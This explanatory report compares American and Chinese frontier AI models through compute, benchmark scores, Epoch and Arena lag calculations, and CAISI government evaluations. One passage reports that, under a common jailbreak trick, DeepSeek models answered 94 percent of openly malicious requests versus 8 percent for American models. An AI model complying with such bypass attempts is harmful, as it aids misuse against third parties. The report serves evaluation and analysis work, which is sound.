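# The American Lead in Frontier AI Models: How Large It Is and What Drives It

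## Who is competing and what being ahead means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most come from companies in the United States and China, and the American lead is the distance between the best American models and the best Chinese ones. BNN Bloomberg's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, reports that the United States has outpaced China for years in model capability, research and citations, but that China is catching up rapidly despite American restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the same story, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile". By late November, CNBC was reporting that new chip restrictions could widen the gap through 2027. People who disagree about the lead are often measuring different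 things, and some mean different things by "ahead".

### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a large network of numbers, called parameters, that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Laboratories find good values for the parameters by training the model, which takes computing power, or compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Specialised chips do nearly all of this arithmetic because they can perform enormous numbers of simple operations at the same time.

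Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model works through a mass of text and other data in small pieces (tokens) and predicts each next piece. After every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct answer becomes a little more probable. A common rule of thumb for the cost is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Of the 6, about 2 pays for the prediction and about 4 for the correction. Take Qwen4-Max, the newest large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TecAdmin (2026), a technical site that compiled the releases of November, but each token passes through only 71 billion of them, a design known as mixture of experts. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption, for the sake of the arithmetic), the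 rule would give about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip that sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need some 400 years for that. Five thousand of them would need a month, provided that fast links let them exchange results continuously, which is why laboratories want their training chips in very large clusters. Meta trained its current flagship at Prometheus, a data centre that Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as gigawatt-scale, meaning that it draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

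Algorithmic progress means improvements that give the same capability for less compute. A laboratory with fewer chips has an obvious reason to look for them.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model for reasoning, coding and following instructions, usually in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Elon Musk described this sequence for the next Grok model in November, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. He said that pretraining was finished, the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning, and the model was in reinforcement learning, with its test scores beginning to climb. Reinforcement learning needs chips too, since the model must write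 out every attempt before a grader can score it.

Some of the fine-tuning examples come from other models. For the earlier Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI regenerated them with Grok 4.5 and used automatic checks to filter out the bad ones (*Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Laboratories routinely reuse their own models this way, and the dispute between American and Chinese laboratories is over distilling someone else's.

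Meta offers some evidence that post-training cannot fully make up for weak pretraining. It compared Muse Wonder Full with its older Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, the new model did better on the others than the old model's trend predicted, and Meta credits the larger, stronger base model. Meta was comparing two of its own models on tasks it chose. If the effect is general, though, a laboratory short of pretraining compute could catch up on popular tests and still be behind on work its models were not trained for.

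Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. By the same rule of thumb, each token takes about 2 × N operations, or 142 billion for Qwen4-Max. That is far less than training takes, but it recurs for every token. The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory each time, so memory speed is often the limit, and AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked kind that few firms can make. Demand can outgrow supply quickly. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, an agent that keeps working after its user has left, went from under 100,000 daily users in early September to over 600,000 in late October, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). The company then cut users' weekly allowances, and Musk wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving the product was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Many of the chips that serve users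 could also train models or be rented to another laboratory, so serving a popular product can leave fewer chips for training the next model.

### The laboratories and their flagships

The five American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google and Meta, which build models alongside their search and social media businesses; and Elon Musk's xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI. Three of the five replaced their best models within ten days in November.

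| Laboratory | Country | Flagship, early December 2026 | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | by November |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | 16 November |
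| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | by mid-November |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.4 | November |
| MiniMax | China | M4 | 3 December |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan 4 | by mid-November |

OpenAI released two models at once. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model", while Sol is cheaper and meant for everyday work. Google's Gemini 4 is a family of four models, and Google calls Carbon its most capable at reasoning. Anthropic also sells the model behind Fable 5.2 as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is sold only to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. SpaceXAI was between versions. On 29 November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, listed Grok 4.8 as reportedly still in beta testing, with no release date.

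Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent are large internet companies with income from other businesses, while Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are younger firms that depend on their models. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a November round-up from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.4 added image understanding and extended its coding to game development, 3D modelling and mechanical design. The state newspaper Global Times reported that MiniMax adapted M4 to run on chips from Huawei and from Alibaba's chip unit. That adaptation is for inference; training a model on such chips is a separate and harder task.

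DeepSeek and ByteDance are also major Chinese competitors. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous with its R1 model in 2025 and recently published the code it uses to run models on Huawei chips. ByteDance, which created TikTok, builds the Doubao models.

The two groups also differ in how they release their models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. The November flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all closed. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights. Alibaba attracted its following with open-weight models but kept Qwen4-Max closed.

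### Turning points

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States imposes its first broad controls on AI chips for China | Chinese laboratories lose legal access to the best American chips |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | It sets the level that Chinese laboratories spend the next period trying to reach |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model | A Chinese model comes close to the newest kind of American one, and anyone can download it |
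| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranks third in the world for model intelligence | A start-up under chip controls stands just behind the American leaders |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese firms' use of American chips in foreign data centres | The controls reach computing power that Chinese firms rent as well as chips that they buy |

Export controls are the American rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips or chipmaking tools to certain countries. A chip's rating under these rules depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The November rule covers remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in another country's data centres. MiniMax's M4 was the first major upgrade from a Chinese laboratory after that rule, according to a Bloomberg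 report cited by Global Times. M4 is a poor test of the rule's effect because it appeared within weeks of the rule, so most of its training must have happened earlier.

### Three meanings of being ahead

Being ahead can mean having the best model at a given date. Evaluators judge this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. A held-out benchmark is kept private so that nobody can train on it. Each benchmark covers a narrow field, so several organisations combine results from many of them into a single score. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from which models succeed at which tasks.

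Even so, which model is best depends on the task and the settings. In the score table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 gets 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, against 42.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9 to 51.4. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs another composite index, also ranked Fable 5.2 first in late November, but only at its most expensive setting. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied at 62 one setting lower. The lead can also change quickly. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI replaced eight days later with a model that scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at under a third of the cost. Rojas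 (2026) reported these figures, which are OpenAI's own, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

A lead can also be measured in time. The lag at capability level c is T₂(c) − T₁(c), where T₁(c) is when the leader reaches that level and T₂(c) is when the follower does. A lag and a score gap can give readers very different impressions of the same lead. Suppose the best score on some index is 150 and rises by 12 points a year. A follower six months behind is then 6 points short, or 4 percent.

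Nobody can know the current lag, because it can be measured only once the follower reaches the leader's level. A figure published today therefore describes levels that the leader passed some time ago. For the leader's newest level, the lag is known only to be at least the time since the leader reached it. The measured lag also depends on whether one uses the dates when laboratories finish models or the later dates when they release them. If one uses release dates, a long safety review at one company makes its rivals' lag look shorter.

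The last meaning of being ahead is having the models that the most people and businesses use. The strongest model need not be the most widely used, because users also consider price, whether they may modify a model and whether they can run it on their own machines. In a related point, a United Nations scientific panel wrote in a 22 November briefing, summarised by Xinhua, that countries can gain AI capability by using existing systems or adapting open-weight ones, as well as by building frontier models.

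Alibaba's Qwen shows that a country can be ahead in one sense and behind in another. The Qwen family is the most downloaded open-weight model family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, so China leads in that market, but it trails on the best model. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, it advertised higher coding scores than those of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had replaced a week before. Fable 5.1 also has the lowest score of the five models on both coding benchmarks in Anthropic's table, behind one model each from OpenAI and Google and two others from Anthropic.

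Qwen's popularity comes from models like Qwen4-35B-A3B, not from its flagship, which nobody can download. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B openly in early December, and judging by its name, it has about one seventieth of the flagship's parameters. Download counts exclude closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are evidence that China leads among models people run themselves, but they aren't a measure of overall use.

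## What public benchmarks and leaderboards say about the gap

In public scores from 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the test. Estimates of the lag in time range from about one month to ten. Much of the spread exists because people compute gaps in different ways and from scores on different scales. Several of the figures agree once they are converted to the same unit.

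### Arena's votes

Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players, so a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, reported that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 rating points, or 2.7 percent.

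The standard formula for the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. For d = 39 it gives 0.556. Voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, and two equal models would split the votes 50 to 50.

The 2.7 percent figure is much less informative. It is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of about 1,450, which is an arbitrary number because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be nearly 9 percent.

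Arena also measures only what voters notice. If both models answer a question well, people choose on style, and few visitors bring problems hard enough to separate the strongest models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July, the first Chinese model to do so. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), points out that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model then seven months old.

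### LiveBench and the ceiling

LiveBench scores models from 0 to 100 on questions, puzzles and tasks, so percentage gaps between scores are meaningful. In the best-known comparison based on it, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 percent, a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Lea's figure had been 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, and between 10 and 15 percent over the preceding year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

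The gap is larger when measured by errors. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's made about 14 percent more errors. The 3 percent difference in scores is probably the fairer measure for somebody choosing a chatbot, but the 14 percent matters more for somebody who wants to run a model unattended through a long job, where one error can spoil everything after it.

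As models approach the maximum, their scores bunch together even if the difference in ability stays the same. Item response theory gives a way to see by how much. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50 percent) and a is the slope, which says how sharply scores respond to ability. Take two models with abilities of 157 and 162 and a slope of 0.1, which is an invented value. On an old benchmark with a difficulty of 130 they score 93.7 and 96.1, a gap of 2.5 percent. On a new one with a difficulty of 160 they score 42.6 and 55.0, and the gap is 23 percent.

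The ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole fall on LiveBench from 9 percent to 3. If the difference in ability had stayed constant, the formula would give a gap of 9 percent only when the leading model scored about 43, roughly half of what Anthropic's best model scored in October. The leader is unlikely to have doubled its score in five months, so some of the narrowing is probably real. DeepSeek's model still ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

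Exame also reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 81 on command-line tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85, while on long programming tasks they scored 13 and 26. Even after the formula removes the effect of the ceiling, the second gap is about three times the first. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by more on long tasks, and an average over many short tasks would mostly hide this.

### Artificial Analysis changes its tests

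In August, the Artificial Analysis index combined nine evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from that month, listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. The two Chinese models were 3 points, or 5 percent, behind Claude Opus 5. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that by late November the index had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, a gap of 18 points, or 28 percent.

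Between August and November, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added benchmarks. That probably explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than its predecessor had in August, since Moonshot is unlikely to have built a much worse model. Harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores, as in the example above, so the same difference in ability would look larger in November. Anthropic had also released a stronger model by then. Separating the two effects would require scores for the same models under both methods. Until someone publishes those scores, the rise from 5 to 28 percent isn't evidence that the American lead grew.

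It would be unfair to blame Artificial Analysis for changing its tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that measuring all historical models on one set of benchmarks is a mistake because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. If an index never changes, models eventually score near its maximum and it can no longer distinguish between them, but changing the tests makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

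An index's scores also depend on how it weights its benchmarks. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index in July. The blogger considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, partly because it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is.

### How Epoch measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, because Epoch fits the formula above to all its benchmark results at once. A model does not need to have taken every test. For example, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130 in Anthropic's version of the index. Claude 3 Opus has an ability slightly below that, so the formula predicts a score a little under 50 percent, and the model scored 50.4 percent.

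Epoch sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its zero point is therefore as arbitrary as Arena's, so percentage comparisons between ECI scores are also meaningless.

On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. According to its published method, Epoch measures for each day how long it has been since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages these daily lags.

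DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for checking this. It came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.4 on 12 September 2024, and o1 had scored 142.3 on 17 December. No American model scored higher than R1 until o1, so the stated rule gives a lag of about one month, whereas Epoch reports a minimum of four months.

The four-month lag is the time between the releases of o1-mini and R1. The maximum of 14 months fits the same reading, since Epoch explains it as the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that matched it, in May 2024. Under the rule as Epoch describes it, that lag would have been three months at most, because the American leaders of early 2024 had barely moved beyond GPT-4. Epoch therefore seems to have counted from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one had matched, which gives longer lags.

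Both counts are correct. R1 appeared four months after the American model it had overtaken and one month after the first American model at its own level. The American frontier had jumped almost six points in one day in December, and R1's score fell in the middle of that range. Because the lag can differ a great deal from one level of capability to the next, the table shows it at many levels. The lags are our calculations from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The table leaves out two American models that beat the previous leader by less than half a point.

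| American leader | ECI | Release | First Chinese model with at least that score | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 31 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
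| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 Mar 2026 | none by 1 September | | over 5.9 |

The eight completed lags average 6.4 months, close to Epoch's figure of seven. They seem to have shortened, from an average of 9.4 months before o3 to 5.3 from o3 onwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks because these averages exclude the levels that Chinese laboratories had yet to reach, which could still produce long lags. By 1 September, the lag behind GPT-5.4 Pro was already longer than the lag behind GPT-5.3 Codex.

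The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At 154.7, K3 would have passed Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 Pro, and the last American leader it had matched would be almost eight months older than K3. At 159.7, it would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro, and the difference would be a little over four months. Scores also change between editions as Epoch adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in the December 2025 edition and 146.5 in the September 2026 edition. Even the famous maximum gap depends on the edition. In the later one, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from a month later.

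### From points to months

A gap in points and a lag in months are connected by the speed of the leader:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points ÷ leader's points per year

Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Its earlier estimate was about 15. Models without reasoning training had advanced by 6 points a year, so a gap of a given number of points corresponded to more than twice as many months in 2023 as it does now.

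When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, the leading American model was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. K3 scored 157.3, which is 5.2 points lower, or 4.4 months behind at a rate of 14 points a year. Comparing release dates gives nearly the same answer, because the first American model to score above 157.3, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out 4.4 months before K3. The gap is also 3.2 percent of Claude Fable 5's score, but the resemblance to the LiveBench figure is a coincidence, because the percentage depends on where the index places its zero.

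scaling01 worked through the same release with several definitions. For the last American model below K3 and the first one above it, the blogger obtained lags of 5.3 and 4.4 months on a preliminary home-made ECI score of 155.5. Epoch's later score was almost two points higher but fell between the same two American models, so the bracket survived. A smooth line through each country's best models gave 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model-to-model bracket was only 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend line gave 2.9. So for one Chinese model, on one day, the lag ran from about one month to six.

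Of these I would put most weight on the ECI bracket.

 It allows for the difficulty of the tests, and it does not assume that either country advances along a smooth line.

Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 8 points on average and by four months. These figures seem inconsistent at first, because at 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points should equal 6.4 to 6.9 months.

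The difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, refits the index to each resample and compares the open model with an older closed one. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This shortens the lag, because an open model can count as caught up when it is probably still somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months, close to what the points imply.

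Comparing open with closed models also differs from comparing China with the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed. In late May, its Qwen3.7-Max scored 2.6 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a lead of about two months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also compared open Chinese models with the American frontier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's result in September, and Ahmed later put Mozilla's range at three to six months.

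One widely repeated estimate of the gap, six to seven months, covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models for Epoch, using a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity, and found it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Ahmed's article gives six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, apparently based on the same analysis. Epoch's general index may well give a similar answer for GLM-5.3, but Barry's result can't establish that.

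### What public tests miss

Public benchmark questions are available to anyone, so some end up in pretraining data by accident. Laboratories can also practise on similar tasks during post-training, which raises scores more than it raises underlying ability. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. American government testers, using their own tests, found a similar gap of about eight months.

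Ihle's result matters for every lag above because the ECI and Artificial Analysis rely heavily on public benchmarks. Epoch warns that its open-to-closed lag may be an underestimate for this reason. However, Ihle's analysis predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions in private tests or check whether they favour one kind of model.

Developers have reasons to aim for high scores on the public indexes. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August newsletter post, notes that a high score on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects share prices and helps laboratories keep raising money. It also reports that many companies choose which training data to buy based on the benchmarks where they trail. This practice is common across the industry, so it does not by itself favour China, but knowing which tests it is losing gives a follower a clearer idea of what to buy.

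Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. By the blogger scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. The list had no tests of cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and almost none of mathematics, where K3 was weak in Epoch's results. It also had no measure of how much text a model generates to reach an answer. Scaling01 accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of current American models but rejected any broader claim.

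A leaderboard can rank only the models its owner can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April for a restricted programme, but Epoch had no score for it. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into an estimated ECI of 161, with a 90 percent range of 158 to 166. In Epoch's September table, the first American model above 161 is GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. If the estimate is right and the February version was the one Anthropic later announced, an American laboratory had reached that level 58 days earlier than Epoch's table shows, and any Chinese lag at that level is about two months longer than the index will show.

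## What government testers found with tests of their own

Unlike public leaderboards, government testers can write tests that no laboratory has seen and examine American models with some of the safeguards switched off. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. The most important figure from either is CAISI's estimate, published in May 2026, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the mix of tests, and CAISI's next full report put another Chinese model only about six months behind.

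### The first two evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. DeepSeek's models were also easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

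CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. It was the best Chinese model up to then, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was three months older. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent and Kimi scored 40 percent. GPT-5 also led by 63 percent to 56 on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in published software. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent and Kimi 89.3, and Kimi was slightly ahead on problems from Stanford's mathematics tournament. Neither of these two reports converted the gap into months. Later evaluations show much the same pattern, with near parity on knowledge and mathematics and a wide gap on long practical tasks.

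### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list in advance, so it could not drop a test because the Chinese model had done well on it. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result.

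The testers ran V4 on their own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and they checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On tasks with many steps, every model used the same agent program and had the same budget of weighted tokens, so that none could score higher just by working longer. The budget was one million for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. An output token counts in full and a new input token counts as 0.23. Every input token, including text that the model rereads at each step, adds another 0.02. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes 20 million input tokens in total uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens.

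CAISI then combined the results with the simplest form of item response theory. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is Epoch's index formula without the slope, and with δ for a single task instead of a whole benchmark. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the actual record of passes and failures most probable. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high θ. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to each of the five fields.

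When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ), so the first model's odds divided by the second's are e^(θ₁ − θ₂) whatever the task. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds, the same convention as Arena's. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The gap is 460 points, and

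odds ratio = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

CAISI's page on V4 gives the scale as a rounded three times the odds for every 200 points, which produces an odds ratio between 12 and 13. Each score also has a 95 percent interval of 28 points either way, so any ratio from about 11 to 18 is plausible.

Fourteen times the odds means less than fourteen times the success rate. If V4 solves a task 10 percent of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 61 percent of the time. If V4 solves it 50 percent of the time, the prediction for GPT-5.5 is 93 percent. On easy tasks, which V4 solves 90 percent of the time, the prediction is 99 percent, a difference few users would notice.

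The fourteenfold ratio does not show up in benchmark averages either. Suppose V4 has a 10 percent chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 90 percent chance on each of the rest. It would average 50 percent. GPT-5.5, with fourteen times the odds on every task, would average 80 percent, and the odds ratio between those averages is only 4. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

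To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for the American model most similar to V4. This was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The trend lines that CAISI drew through each country's best models were also about eight months apart. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the top American score rose by about 460 points in those eight months, so the best American model's odds of solving a given task rose tenfold about every seven months.

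### Eight months or two?

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table shows CAISI's scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
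| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

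DeepSeek's claim is right for part of this table. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was about level with it in science. The disagreement comes mostly from three tests that DeepSeek left out of its report: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. V4 was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 behind GPT-5.5 on these three tests.

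V4 fell from 74 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, to 44 on PortBench, a held-out one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by a similar amount, from 73 to 41, which is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek trained V4 for the public tests. Perhaps both developers prepared for the public test, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder, and harder tests spread models further apart. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and it has the widest gap of the nine tests. So I suspect that difficulty and the kind of work explain more of the difference between a two-month lead and an eight-month one than secrecy does. Two held-out tests are too few to be sure, though, and Ihle's comparison of public and private benchmarks did point to secrecy.

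V4's 32 percent score on the hacking challenges is less reliable than the other scores because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the fitted formula to estimate the rest. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises that such estimates should account for why results are missing, but CAISI does not give the reason.

V4 was good value for its ability. To compare costs fairly, the testers excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In the 2025 evaluation, by contrast, one American model matched V3.1 at a 35 percent lower cost. Much of V4's advantage probably comes from its low price for input that DeepSeek's servers had already processed, because agents reread a great deal.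 DeepSeek charged a fifth as much as OpenAI for this input, but more than twice as much for new input.

### What the choice of tests does to the lag

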